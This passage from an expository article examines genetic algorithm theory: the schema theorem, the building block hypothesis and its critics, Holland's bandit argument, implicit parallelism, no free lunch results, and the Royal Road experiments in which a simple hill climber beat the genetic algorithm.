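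Burjorjee considers these assumptions unacceptably strong, mainly because there are far more ways for them to fail than to hold. This argument isn't decisive. Most conceivable fitness functions have no structure that any method could use, but nobody picks a problem at random from all conceivable ones. Burjorjee also accepts that genetic algorithms often succeed and that some structure must be responsible. The objection is more convincing when applied to how people build their encodings. Burjorjee compares advice to supply plenty of building blocks to advice to buy low and sell high, because there is no principled way to follow it in a particular case. So practitioners had little reason to think their own encodings met the assumptions.

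Chance also matters, because populations in practice seldom exceed about 1,000 strings, and at that size luck can easily outweigh a small advantage. Abundant blocks with slight advantages would therefore not be enough. Many of the blocks would need to contain parts so far above average that selection favours those parts despite the noise, and Burjorjee found no defender of the hypothesis who had addressed this problem.

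Holland expected building blocks to be common for a very general reason. In a 2000 paper, which Burjorjee quotes at length, he proposed a "building block thesis", according to which most of what we know about the world depends on descriptions and mechanisms made from elementary parts that are easy to identify and recombine. His examples include atoms and molecules, the sounds of speech, and the internal combustion engine, whose inventors combined gears, a sparking device and other existing components. He thought the schema theorem showed how the thesis applied to genetic algorithms.

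Burjorjee replies that the thesis is too vague for any observation to refute it. It doesn't specify who has to find the parts easy to identify, and nobody could check a claim about "most" of our knowledge without an inventory of everything. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is not scientific if no conceivable event could refute it. Burjorjee adds that anyone can defend any hypothesis by first asserting a grander version of it as a general truth about the world.

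This is a fair criticism of the thesis, but the building block hypothesis itself can be tested. A researcher can take a particular problem and encoding, sample the short schemata, and check whether good ones are common and combine well. Even if the thesis is true, it is a poor substitute for that work. Engines consist of reusable parts, but a programmer's encoding of an engine may not put each part in a few neighbouring bits, and a good part from one design may not improve another.

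### Do the theorem and the hypothesis contradict each other?

Thornton went further and argued that the theorem and the hypothesis are incompatible. The theorem guarantees growth only for short schemata, but under the hypothesis the algorithm joins blocks into longer ones. If each block joins two from the previous level and is at least as long as the two combined, blocks with a defining length of 1 lead to blocks of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, which soon exceed the theorem's limit. Thornton also argued that the theorem assumes each schema contributes to fitness regardless of the rest of the string, whereas the hypothesis requires blocks to affect one another. Thornton concluded that the algorithm works well only where theory guarantees that it will not.

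The argument about length treats a lower bound as a forecast. Thornton writes that an above-average schema over the limit will receive fewer trials in later generations, but the theorem implies only that growth is no longer guaranteed. To find out what really happens, one has to include the schemata that crossover creates. Stephens and Waelbroeck (2000), in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, do this with an exact equation. If S is the proportion of selected parents that match a schema, then without mutation the expected proportion in the next generation is

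S − pc/(L − 1) × the sum, over every cut inside the schema, of (S − left × right),

where "left" and "right" are the proportions of selected parents that match the part of the schema on each side of the cut. As before, pc is the crossover probability and L the length of the strings. The product, left × right, is the chance that two parents can supply the two parts. If it is larger than S, crossover creates more copies than it destroys.

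A longer schema then does better than a shorter one, because more of the cuts fall inside it. In the earlier example of 21-bit strings, 12 of 100 selected parents match the schema, and each of its two fixed bits appears in half of the parents. Crossover raises the expected number of matches to about 19 if the defining length is 15, but only to about 13 if it is 2. The hypothesis describes roughly this situation, in which two blocks have each become common but seldom occur together. Stephens and Waelbroeck conclude that there is no general preference for short schemata. Their conclusion resolves Thornton's contradiction, but it also counts against Goldberg's account, which defines building blocks as short.

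Thornton's argument about interaction fails against the one-generation theorem, which allows for any amount of interaction because it uses the fitness observed in the current population. The theorem holds even for the needle problem, an extreme case of interaction in which no part of the needle raises fitness without the rest. Thornton's argument is stronger against Goldberg's verbal version, because a schema can grow exponentially only if it keeps its advantage as the population around it changes.

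The hypothesis does not need strong interaction in any case. The next table is for two positions at opposite ends of a string, in a large population where the four combinations of bits are equally common. It shows how the proportion of strings with 1 in both positions changes from its starting value of 25%, calculated with the exact equation and again with a crossover probability of 0.7.

| Fitness of 00, 01, 10 and 11 | 11 after selection | 11 after crossover | Schema theorem's lower bound |
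|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 3 (each 1 adds the same amount) | 37.5% | 38.6% | 11.3% |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 (a 1 is useless alone) | 40.0% | 37.2% | 12.0% |

In both cases the combination spreads, although it spans the whole string and the theorem guarantees only that at least 11% or 12% of the population will have it. In the first case the two bits don't interact, and crossover helps bring them together. In the second they raise fitness only as a pair, and crossover separates more pairs than it forms. So there is some truth in Thornton's suspicion. The more a good combination depends on having all its parts, the less selection favours the parts separately, and the less crossover can help assemble them.

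The exact equation also shows that crossover assembles larger schemata from smaller ones on every problem, even where this doesn't help. Suppose all strings are equally fit, and at two given positions half of them have 10 and the other half have 01. Repeated crossover will tend to produce a population in which a quarter of the strings have 11 at those positions, although 11 is no better than any other combination.

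## Was the genetic algorithm ever shown to search optimally?

No, although Holland's 1975 book claimed that a genetic algorithm divides its trials among schemata in a nearly optimal way. The schema theorem is true, despite its limits as an explanation, but the argument for near-optimality contains a mathematical error.

### A gambler with two arms to pull

The argument starts from a statistics problem called the two-armed bandit. A gambler has N coins to spend on a slot machine with two arms. Each arm pays random amounts around a fixed average, and the gambler doesn't know which average is higher. Coins spent on the worse arm earn less on average, but a gambler who settles too early on the arm that looks better may spend nearly everything on the wrong one. Holland thought every adaptive system faces this conflict between trying new things and using what already works.

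Mitchell sketches the calculation. Suppose that n of the N coins go to the arm that ends up looking worse, and let q be the probability that it is really the better one. Then

expected loss = difference between the averages × [q × (N − n) + (1 − q) × n].

A larger n makes a mistake less likely but increases the loss if there is no mistake. Holland looked for the n that minimises the loss, and Dan Frantz later corrected an approximation in the derivation. In the solution, the number of coins for the better-looking arm, N − n, grows roughly exponentially with the number for the other arm, n. It is approximately e^(cn), where c depends on the payoffs.

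Holland then treated each schema as an arm and the average fitness of its members as the payoff. The schema theorem implies that a schema receives exponentially more trials as long as it keeps its advantage. Since the gambler's best strategy also gives exponentially more trials to the arm that looks better, Holland concluded that the genetic algorithm comes close to the best strategy for a vast number of schemata at once.

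### The error in the bandit argument

No gambler can follow the formula, because it requires knowing in advance which arm will look worse at the end. A gambler can instead play both arms equally often for a fixed number of rounds, then spend the remaining coins on the arm with the higher average. Holland claimed that this loses as little as possible when N is large.

*Reflections on Bandit Problems and Selection Methods in Uncertain Environments* (Rudolph, 1997) showed that Holland's rule is optimal only if the gambler must fix the number of trial rounds beforehand, which nothing requires. In a sequential test, a method developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, the gambler checks the evidence after every round and stops as soon as it is strong enough. Clear results end the trial early, so only unclear cases take long.

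Suppose the arms have normally distributed payoffs with averages of 11 and 10 and a standard deviation of 2 each. As in Rudolph's analysis, the gambler knows these figures but not which arm has the higher average. If the gambler tunes each rule as well as possible, Rudolph's formulas give approximately the following results.

| Coins | Trial rounds, fixed rule | Expected loss, fixed rule | Average trial rounds, sequential test | Expected loss, sequential test |
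|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71 | 85 | 31 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 139 | 154 | 50 | 54 |

The fixed rule loses 2.4 times as much with 10,000 coins and 2.9 times as much with a million. Rudolph proved that the ratio keeps rising towards four, and called Holland's claim "untenable". Macready and Wolpert (1996) had already corrected what they described as an error in the literature on this problem and on the supposed optimality of genetic algorithms for solving it. They published the analysis in a journal in 1998 as *Bandit problems and the exploration/exploitation tradeoff*.

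A factor of four is small enough that the fixed rule could loosely be called near-optimal, but a genetic algorithm does not follow that rule either. Suppose the machine's owner adds 100 to every payoff in the example. The gambler's problem stays the same, because the difference between the arms and the spread of the payoffs do not change. Roulette-wheel selection, however, depends on the ratio between payoffs. Before the change, each generation multiplies the better arm's trials, relative to the worse arm's, by 1.1, and afterwards by only about 1.009. Growth is exponential in both cases, but the two rates can't both be optimal for the same problem.

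Rudolph also applied tournament selection, in which individuals compete and the fitter one reproduces, to the gambler's problem. In the simplest case the population has two members, one for each arm, and a single comparison decides which arm gets all the remaining coins. With the payoffs above, that comparison picks the wrong arm 36% of the time, and the expected loss with 10,000 coins is about 3,600. Having more coins does not reduce the chance of a mistake. Rudolph got acceptable results from a larger population arranged in a line, where members compete only with their neighbours. This works like a sequential test, but only if the user adjusts the population size to the number of trials and the difficulty of the problem.

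### Schemata are not separate arms

In 1989, Grefenstette and Baker identified a separate fault in the analogy between schemata and arms. Their example, as Mitchell presents it, resembles the earlier three-bit problem in which 111 is the best string. Strings that begin with 111 have a fitness of 2, those that begin with 0 have 1, and all others have 0. A good gambler would put most of their coins on `0***`, which has the higher average over all possible strings, but a genetic algorithm soon gives most of its trials to `1***`.

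On a slot machine, more plays give a better estimate of an arm's average. Here, more trials of `1***` give no better estimate of its average over all strings, because nearly all of them are trials of `111*`. The arms overlap, and what happens to one changes the payoffs the algorithm observes from another. This behaviour is useful to someone who wants the best string, since the good gambler's strategy would have concentrated on strings with half the fitness. The example is therefore a problem for the analogy more than for the algorithm.

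According to Mitchell, Holland responded that the algorithm plays many smaller machines rather than one with every schema as an arm. Each machine contains only schemata that compete for the same positions. For example, `0***` and `1***` form one machine, and the four ways to fill two chosen positions form another. Even for these smaller machines, Holland expected near-optimal play only where the population's fitness is distributed fairly uniformly within the competing schemata. Grefenstette and Baker's function violates this condition at the first bit.

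Selection also tends to undermine the condition, because each generation is a biased sample of the one before. Whitley notes that the average fitness of all the strings in a schema is relevant only for the first generation or two. Mitchell thought it unclear how well Holland's revised picture describes real genetic algorithms. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* describes an idealised algorithm that samples schemata independently, which an ordinary population does not do.

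### Counting schemata

Holland's other reason for expecting efficient search was implicit parallelism, the idea that scoring one string gives evidence about every schema it matches. According to a widely repeated estimate, a population of N strings usefully processes about N³ schemata.

Whitley gives a derivation based on work by Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette. In a population of 1,024 random 64-bit strings, each additional fixed bit halves the number of strings that match a schema, so a schema with seven fixed bits has about eight matches. The derivation assumes that this is a large enough sample. There are about 80 billion schemata with exactly seven fixed bits, well above the cube of the population size (N³), which is about 1.1 billion. The same calculation works for strings of at least 64 bits and populations from 64 to about a million.

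The estimate that a population of N strings processes about N³ schemata does not hold for every population size. Strings of 20 bits have about 3.5 billion schemata in total, so a population of 2,000 cannot process 8 billion of them. According to Bertoni and Dorigo (1993), in *Implicit parallelism in genetic algorithms*, Holland's result is that for populations of about 2^l strings, the number of schemata processed is at least of the order of N³/√l, with the same parameter l. They extended this result, which is the case β = 1, to populations of 2^(βl) for any positive β.

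The exponent in the N³ estimate reflects the choice of population size N as much as any strength of the algorithm. A stretch of 2l positions has about 8^l/√(πl) schemata with l fixed bits. Ignoring the square root, this is roughly N³ if N is 2^l, since 8^l is the cube of 2^l, but only about N^1.5 if N is 4^l.

Even where the estimate is correct, it isn't evidence that the algorithm searches well. Whitley's derivation counts the schemata in a random initial population, before the algorithm has selected or recombined anything, so random search would "process" just as many. The count also doesn't involve the fitness function, so it is the same for an easy problem as for one in which every string but the best gets the same score. And the averages for all 80 billion schemata come from the same 1,024 scores, so they cannot all be independent.

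In *Implicit Parallelism*, Wright, Vose and Rowe (2003) more bluntly called the traditional use of the term "implicit parallelism" a "fundamental mistake" and wrote that genetic algorithms get no processing leverage from schemata. They proposed using the name for a theorem of their own. Under this theorem, one can calculate how crossover and mutation change the proportions of schemata at some chosen positions while ignoring all the other positions, and this holds for every choice of positions simultaneously. It does not hold for selection, except in the trivial case where all the strings in each schema have the same fitness. But selection is the only step that uses fitness, and any advantage over random search has to come from fitness.

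The old idea still affected practice. Radcliffe wrote in 1991 that people regarded algorithms with other representations largely as heuristics rather than as principled methods, because the standard theory depended on schemata and implicit parallelism.

### Does the algorithm at least find the best solution eventually?

A weaker guarantee than optimal search would be that the algorithm reaches the best solution if it runs long enough. *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Rudolph, 1994) defines an algorithm as convergent if the probability that its current population contains a best string approaches 1 as the number of generations increases. It proves that the standard algorithm never converges in this sense, whatever the crossover operator, starting population or fitness function, provided that fitness is positive and not all strings are equally fit.

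The proof treats the algorithm as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. Mutation has some chance, perhaps tiny, of turning any string into any other. Any population can therefore follow any other in a single generation, and each has a fixed positive probability in the long run. Some populations lack the best string, so the long-run probability that the population contains it is below 1, and the algorithm will find it and lose it again infinitely often.

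This may be less serious than it sounds, because the theorem holds whether the best string is missing from the population nearly always or almost never. For example, if all four members of a population are copies of the best eight-bit string and the mutation rate is 0.001, the chance that mutation alters all four in one generation is about four in a billion.

An easy remedy is to keep a separate copy of the best string found so far, and Rudolph proved that the algorithm then converges. But the copy takes no part in the evolution, and random search with the same record-keeping would also find the best string eventually. Checking every string in turn would find it too, though for 64-bit strings this would take nearly 600 years at a billion strings per second. Rudolph acknowledged that convergence in the limit is of no practical interest and that the useful question is how long the algorithm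 takes.

### What the no free lunch theorem rules out

Holland's argument for near-optimal search made no particular assumption about the fitness function. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a result about how much any method can achieve on those terms. It has the following conditions:

- the set of candidate solutions and the set of possible scores are both finite;
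- each method learns about the problem only by scoring candidates, and only distinct candidates count as evaluations;
- the measure of performance depends only on the sequence of scores obtained;
- the average gives equal weight to every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

Under these conditions, all methods have the same average performance after the same number of evaluations. The theorem covers genetic algorithms, hill climbers, random search and even a method that always moves to the worst neighbour.

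A small example shows why. There are 16 ways to give each of the four two-bit strings a score of 0 or 1, and each is a different search problem. Suppose a method has tried 00 and 01 and obtained scores of 0 and 1. Four of the 16 problems fit these results. The string 10 scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, and the same is true of 11. The scores so far don't help in choosing the next string, so no way of choosing is better than another on average over the 16 problems.

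The theorem therefore rules out the claim that genetic algorithms outperform other methods on average over all possible problems. It also means that success on a few test problems is no reason to expect success on others unless we assume something about how the problems are related. Wolpert and Macready advised readers to be "very wary" of such generalisations.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out large and consistent differences between search methods on the problems that people actually have. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Igel and Toussaint, 2003) explains a sharper version, which covers smaller sets of equally likely problems. All methods perform equally well on average over such a set exactly when it is closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a problem, it also contains every problem made by shuffling the same scores among the candidates.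 Radcliffe's earlier example of all 21 trillion ways to label 16 solutions has this property, so no method could be expected to beat random search there.

Few sets of problems meet this condition. For two-bit strings with scores of 0 or 1, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets qualify, and the fraction falls extremely fast as the strings get longer. Igel and Toussaint also show that realistic restrictions break the condition, such as a limit, below the maximum possible, on how sharply scores can change between neighbouring solutions. When the condition is broken, one method can be better than another, but that doesn't show which is better or by how much. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) states a property of neighbouring solutions' scores under which local search provably does better than blind search in certain circumstances.

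The theorem also does not account for computing time, and it allows two methods with the same average to differ greatly on individual problems. Real genetic algorithms often score the same string more than once, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the equality fails for methods that do this. Researchers still disagree about how relevant the theorem is. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) argues that it can be a poor guide to practical optimisation. That may well be right, but it is an objection to how people apply the theorem, which no experiment can refute.

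### De Jong's reply

De Jong's dissertation had done much to turn the field towards optimisation. But in 1993 De Jong argued that people who judged genetic algorithms as function optimisers had misunderstood what Holland designed them for. Holland was interested in adaptation, where a system has to perform well while it is still learning, so every trial counts towards its total, as every coin does for the gambler. In optimisation, thousands of bad trials waste only computing time, provided that the search finds one excellent solution.

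This is a good answer to the convergence result, and Rudolph accepted in the 1994 paper that finding the optimum of a fixed function was not the algorithm's original purpose. A system that has to adapt to changing conditions may even benefit from never fully converging.

Measuring cumulative payoff also partly answers the no free lunch theorem, because the theorem counts only distinct trials, while an adaptive system can benefit from repeating a good action. In the two-bit example, a method that always tries something new averages 0.5 per trial over the 16 problems. A method that tries two strings and then keeps repeating the better one averages 0.75 per trial from then on. So some methods are better than others over all problems when the aim is cumulative payoff.

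The reply does not establish Holland's claim of optimality, because the two-armed bandit is itself a problem about cumulative payoff, and Holland's rule is not optimal for it. The reply also does not help most users, who wanted a good solution in a reasonable time. Mitchell agreed that exponential allocation suits tasks such as real-time control, but was less sure that it suits a search for the best solution. Mitchell reported that a genetic algorithm combined with a hill climber had often done better in such searches than a genetic algorithm alone.

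## What happened when the hypothesis was tested on problems built to suit it?

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland tested the building block hypothesis on fitness functions made entirely of building blocks. This meant that defenders of the hypothesis could not blame a failure on an encoding with no good blocks, as they could when a genetic algorithm failed on an ordinary problem. The functions were called Royal Road functions because the blocks were expected to give the algorithm an easy path to the best string. The genetic algorithm found that string, but a very simple hill climber found it about ten times faster.

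### Two predictions

The simplest of these functions, R1, divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight adjacent bits. Each block that consists entirely of 1s adds 8 to the fitness, for a maximum of 64. Incomplete blocks add nothing, so a string with a single 0 in every block scores 0 even though it has 56 ones.

R1 has the structure the hypothesis requires. Each complete block is a schema of order 8 and defining length 7, which is short in a 64-bit string. Completing a block always raises fitness, and the blocks never interfere with one another.

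The designers expected the blocks to guide the genetic algorithm to the best string. They expected simple hill climbers to do badly, because a search may have to correct several bits to get from one complete block to two, and it receives no reward until the last bit is right.

The first results seemed to confirm both predictions. Mitchell and colleagues began with a more elaborate function, close to the later R2, that also rewards combinations of blocks. It adds 16 for each of four pairs of neighbouring blocks, 32 for each half of the string and 64 for the whole. Over 50 runs, the genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the best string with crossover and 1,022 without it. A hill climber given the equivalent of 2,000 generations never got beyond 38% of the maximum fitness.

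Removing the rewards for pairs and halves cut the genetic algorithm's average time from 590 generations to 427. The designers had expected it to slow down, because they thought of these rewards as stepping stones. The function without them is R1 plus a bonus for the best string, which doesn't affect the search because the run ends when that string appears. They blamed the slower runs with the rewards on hitchhiking, a side effect of selection that also turned out to slow the algorithm on R1.

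### A different hill climber

In *Relative Building-Block Fitness and the Building Block Hypothesis*, Forrest and Mitchell (1992) compared the genetic algorithm with three hill climbers, each of which starts from a random string and changes one bit at a time.

- Steepest-ascent hill climbing tries all 64 possible flips and keeps the one that raises fitness most.
- Next-ascent hill climbing works through the string from left to right and keeps any flip that raises fitness.
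- Random-mutation hill climbing flips a bit at random and keeps the result unless fitness falls.

When no flip raises fitness, steepest ascent and next ascent restart from a new random string. Random-mutation hill climbing, which Richard Palmer had suggested to the researchers, continues without restarting.

In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest repeated the comparison on R1, running each method 200 times. They counted fitness evaluations because scoring candidates takes most of the computing time in nearly all applications.

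| Method | Mean evaluations to find the best string | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 | 54,208 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 | 5,775 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | never found within 256,000 | – |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | never found within 256,000 | – |

The standard errors of the two means are 2,304 and 186, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. The genetic algorithm was close to the textbook version, with a population of 128, a crossover probability of 0.7 and a mutation rate of 0.005. According to Mitchell, the only modification was a cap of 1.5 on each string's expected number of offspring, which kept a single fit string from taking over the population too quickly.

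### Why accepting ties makes the difference

The second prediction was right about two of the three hill climbers. The successful one differs from them mainly in accepting a new string whose fitness equals the old one's. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest attribute the large difference in performance to this rule.

About 97% of random strings score 0 on R1, and flipping one bit usually leaves the score unchanged. *Convergence of a Recombination-Based Elitist Evolutionary Algorithm on the Royal Roads Test* (2011) describes such regions as plateaus, where a search is expected to behave like a random walk.

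Steepest ascent and next ascent never move along a plateau. From a random start, they can complete only blocks that already have at least seven 1s. They reach the best string only if all eight blocks start that way, which happens about once in 430 billion starts. Each start uses at least 64 evaluations, so 256,000 evaluations allow at most 4,000 starts.

Random-mutation hill climbing lets the bits in unfinished blocks change at random until one of the blocks fills up with 1s. After that, any flip inside the finished block would lower the fitness by 8, so the climber rejects it and the block stays complete. The designers had reasoned that a hill climber would have to get many bits right at once, but this one can keep changing bits for as long as it takes to complete each block.

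### Predicting the hill climber's time

The researchers could also calculate how long random-mutation hill climbing should take. A single block of eight bits takes 301.2 evaluations on average if every flip lands in it. This is a little more than the 256 possible settings of eight bits because a random walk revisits settings it has already tried.

In R1 the flips are spread over eight blocks, but any of the eight can be the first to fill up, so the first block still takes about 301 evaluations. From then on, one flip in eight lands in the finished block and achieves nothing. The second block therefore takes 301.2 × 8/7, or about 344 evaluations. By the time only one block is left, seven flips in eight are useless, and this block alone takes 301.2 × 8, or about 2,410. Adding up all eight gives

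expected evaluations ≈ 301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/8) ≈ 6,549.

The observed mean of 6,179 is about 6%, or two standard errors, below the predicted value, and the researchers considered this reasonable agreement. The schema theorem covers only one generation and gave no comparable prediction for the genetic algorithm.

### Hitchhiking

The genetic algorithm seems to have lost mainly because good blocks spread through the population along with whatever bits were near them. The researchers called this hitchhiking, and population geneticists know the same effect in living things. Belding defines hitchhiking as an increase in harmful or neutral gene variants that are near beneficial ones on the same chromosome.

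Mitchell traces it through a typical run on R1. The initial population contained two copies each of blocks 2, 4 and 8, and none of the other five. The run then went roughly as follows.

1. Strings with a complete block scored 8 while nearly all others scored 0, so selection favoured them strongly. Even with the cap of 1.5 offspring and the worst possible losses from crossover and mutation, two copies can be expected to grow to about 20 in eight generations.
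2. The original strings with blocks 2 and 4 had several 0s in the positions of block 3, which lies between them. As the two blocks spread, these 0s spread too.
3. Crossover seldom removed them, because they were so close. In a given mating, the chance of a cut that separates block 2 from any of the bits in block 3 is about 9%. For the bits in block 8, at the far end of the string, it is about 53%.
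4. The algorithm found a complete block 3 early in the run, and it spread modestly for a while. Strings with blocks 2 and 4 then crowded it out. When the algorithm found block 3 again later, the same thing happened.

Mitchell saw a milder version of the same problem with blocks 1 and 6.

Single-point crossover makes it harder to recover a block in this position. If one parent has blocks 2 and 4 and the other has only block 3, no single cut can produce a child with all three. The algorithm needs at least two matings with cuts in the right places, and block 3 has to survive in the population until the second.

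The schema theorem holds throughout such a run. Blocks 2 and 4 are short and fitter than average, and they multiply as expected. But the theorem describes one schema at a time. The algorithm needs all eight blocks, and the rapid growth of some hinders the rest.

Hitchhiking also explains the odd result with the stepping stones. On the elaborate function, a string with two complete blocks that form a pair scores 32, compared with 8 for a string with one complete block. Strings with the pair could therefore take over nearly the whole population within a few generations, often with many 0s in the other half of the string. Mitchell and colleagues saw other blocks then become rare and sometimes disappear. Without the extra reward, the pair scores only 16, so its takeover is less severe.

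In the same paper, the researchers tried to test the proposed mechanism directly. If the hypothesis is right, the algorithm should spend most of its time waiting for blocks to appear, and then combine them quickly. On the elaborate function, two blocks that form a pair took 179 generations on average to combine after both had appeared. But many blocks had vanished within a generation or two of appearing, and the algorithm had to find them again. When the researchers counted only blocks that lasted at least ten generations, the average fell to 118, based on half as many cases. They called the results somewhat inconclusive but still believed that finding the blocks was the main bottleneck.

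### How fast could a genetic algorithm be?

To find out how well a genetic algorithm could do in principle if the hypothesis were right, the researchers defined an idealised version. It generates a completely random string at each step and saves the first one that contains a complete block. Whenever a later string contains a block that the saved string lacks, the algorithm immediately copies that block into the saved string. According to the hypothesis, a genetic algorithm roughly tries out all the blocks in parallel, keeps the good ones and combines them. The idealised version does this perfectly, though it has no population.

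Its expected time follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are N blocks of K bits each. A random string contains a given block with probability 1/2^K, so the chance that the block has turned up within t steps is 1 − (1 − 1/2^K)^t. Raising this to the power N gives the chance that all N blocks have turned up. Averaging over t then gives approximately

expected evaluations ≈ 2^K × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N) ≈ 2^K(log N + γ),

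where log is the natural logarithm and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For R1, the sum gives about 696 evaluations and the version with the logarithm about 680. A simulation of 200 runs averaged 696.

Random-mutation hill climbing is expected to need about N times as many evaluations as the idealised algorithm, or 2^K × N(log N + γ). Each evaluation by the hill climber tests a change in only one block, whereas each random string in the idealised algorithm is a fresh attempt at all N blocks. On R1, the idealised algorithm is about nine times as fast as the hill climber and 88 times as fast as the real genetic algorithm.

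Nobody can use the idealised algorithm on a real problem, because it has to recognise good blocks. A real search method receives only a total score, with no information about which parts of the string earned it. Mitchell and Forrest point out that someone who knew the blocks would already have the solution. They used the calculation as a lower bound on the number of evaluations a genetic algorithm would need, and as a guide to what a real genetic algorithm should imitate.

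The guide contained conflicting advice. To keep sampling every block independently, an algorithm needs a large population, slow selection and enough mutation. But selection must also be strong enough to preserve the blocks already found, and mutation tends to destroy them. Crossover must combine blocks much faster than the algorithm finds them, and the string must be long enough for the factor of N to matter. The building block hypothesis gave no way to balance these requirements for a given problem.

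### Changing the road

The researchers next designed two functions on which they expected less hitchhiking. R3 has the same eight blocks as R1 but separates them with stretches of 24 bits that have no effect on fitness, so the blocks are no longer close together. Its rewards also rise much less steeply. Every string starts with a fitness of 1. A string with at least one complete block is at level 1 and scores 1.2, a string with a complete pair is at level 2 and scores 1.4, and each further level adds 0.2. In preliminary runs with a population of 2,000, hitchhiking fell significantly, and the population kept copies of all eight blocks throughout.

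R4 drops the separating stretches and doubles the number of blocks to 16, which makes the string 128 bits long. Level 3 requires four neighbouring blocks that form a group, and level 4 requires eight, which is half the string. According to *Heuristic algorithms in Evolutionary Computations and modular organization of biological macromolecules* (2019), R4 is the hardest of the Royal Road functions, because one, two or four complete blocks earn the same score if they are not neighbours.

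This takes away most of what helped the hill climber on R1. Once it has a complete pair, its fitness does not rise again until the other pair in the group is also complete, so it must get 16 bits right with no reward along the way. To go from level 3 to level 4, it must get 32 bits right, and those have about 4.3 billion possible settings. A genetic algorithm can in principle find two pairs on different strings, where selection rewards each, and then join them by crossover.

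Over 37 runs, the genetic algorithm did better than random-mutation hill climbing. It took about as long to reach level 1, but reached levels 2 and 3 much faster, and reached level 3 about twice as often. Neither method reached level 4 within a million evaluations.

This is some evidence that genetic algorithms can exploit building blocks under the right conditions. But the researchers called the results preliminary, and they had changed the algorithm as well as the function. They had increased the population from 128 to 500 and allowed crossover to cut the strings in several places. They had also chosen the new rewards after finding out what went wrong on R1. That is a sensible way to learn when an algorithm works, but it is a weaker test of the original explanation than R1 was. Even with these changes, the algorithm did not reach the optimum.

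Belding designed a version of the Royal Road function that was harder for hill climbers. It keeps the blocks and combinations of the elaborate Royal Road function but changes the rewards and adds small penalties, which Belding called potholes. A climber that starts from one complete block and changes one bit at a time has to lose 0.1 of fitness in a pothole before it can complete the neighbouring block. That loss is small compared with the reward of 1 for a complete block, but random-mutation hill climbing never accepts a loss of any size.

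The potholes stopped random-mutation hill climbing, which never found the best string in 50 runs of up to 256,000 evaluations. Three other hill climbers also never found it. A genetic algorithm with a population of 512 found it in 48 runs, after about 65,000 evaluations on average. Belding then changed one rule in the hill climber so that it would accept a loss of up to 0.1. This lax version found the best string in all 50 runs, after about 6,200 evaluations on average, again about ten times as fast as the genetic algorithm.

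Belding gave the lax climber the depth of the potholes, which is open to objection, but Belding replied that the original climber also assumes a depth, namely zero. The lax climber isn't a serious general-purpose method, and Belding did not think that its success by itself invalidated the building block hypothesis. Its success does show how little information about a problem a hill climber may need to overtake a genetic algorithm, even on a function designed to stop hill climbers.

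### How much the tests count against the hypothesis

The Royal Road experiments covered one basic kind of genetic algorithm and one family of artificial functions. Other settings might have done better on R1, and R1 is unusually easy for hill climbers because they can reach the best string without ever losing fitness. The results give no reason to expect a hill climber to outperform a genetic algorithm by a factor of ten on a practical problem such as turbine design. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) recounts later proofs that crossover helps enormously on some functions.

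The experiments also do not rule out that genetic algorithms combine building blocks. On the elaborate function, crossover reduced the average time by about 40%, roughly as the hypothesis would suggest. The algorithm could have been working as Holland described and still have been slower than a simpler method.

The tests do refute the belief that short, fit, compatible blocks are enough to make a genetic algorithm outperform hill climbers. That belief had seemed to follow from the hypothesis and was a large part of why people cared about it. Mitchell and Forrest concluded that "it is not enough to invoke the Building-Block Hypothesis" to identify the problems that suit a genetic algorithm.

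This result deserves more weight than a result on a single artificial function normally would. Holland and two colleagues had designed the function to favour the genetic algorithm, so nobody could blame the encoding when the hill climber won. Mitchell and colleagues had also set out their expectations beforehand, in a paper for a conference in December 1991. Their prediction turned out wrong, which can hardly happen to an explanation that someone fits to a successful run afterwards.

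The choice of comparison mattered just as much. The first hill climber the researchers tried failed completely, and if they had stopped there, the experiment would have been counted as a success for the hypothesis. The conclusion changed when they tried a method that accepts ties.

Forrest and Mitchell presented their comparison in July 1992, about 17 years after Holland's book. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that users of genetic algorithms generally took the hypothesis as "an article of faith". Testing it earlier would not have been very difficult. Random-mutation hill climbing takes only a few lines of code, and all 200 runs on R1 needed a total of about 1.2 million evaluations of a 64-bit string, which a computer in 1975 could have managed.

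## How was the theory defended, revised and replaced?

After the Royal Road experiments, defenders of the building block hypothesis had to explain why a very simple hill climber had beaten the genetic algorithm on a function made entirely of building blocks. Holland and Goldberg both conceded that the simple genetic algorithm exploits building blocks poorly and recommended better algorithms. Other researchers derived exact equations to replace the schema theorem's lower bound. Computer scientists also began to prove how long particular algorithms take on particular problems. This work now provides much of what people once expected from schema theory.

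### Defending the hypothesis with better algorithms

Holland defended the theory in a 2000 paper, *Building Blocks, Cohort Genetic Algorithms, and Hyperplane-Defined Functions*. In a passage that *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* quotes, he asked whether genetic algorithms are a robust approach to all problems in which building blocks play a key role, and answered "By no means!" He admitted that after years of investigation, researchers still had only limited information about how well the algorithms exploit building blocks. He still believed that good algorithms should exploit them, and he proposed a new class, cohort genetic algorithms, which he expected to be better at searching for new blocks while using those already found. He also designed test functions that let a researcher trace the origin of each improvement during a run. The details of these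 functions are hard to reverse engineer, which makes it hard to tune an algorithm to one particular function.

The cohort design was meant to reduce hitchhiking, which had slowed the genetic algorithm on the Royal Road. In a thesis, Pei compared one version with a standard genetic algorithm and with an island model, which divides the population into groups that occasionally exchange members. The tests used a Royal Road function and one of Holland's new functions. Pei found that the cohort algorithm can reduce hitchhiking in theory, but that the version tested was prone to another form of premature convergence. Other cohort algorithms may not have this problem.

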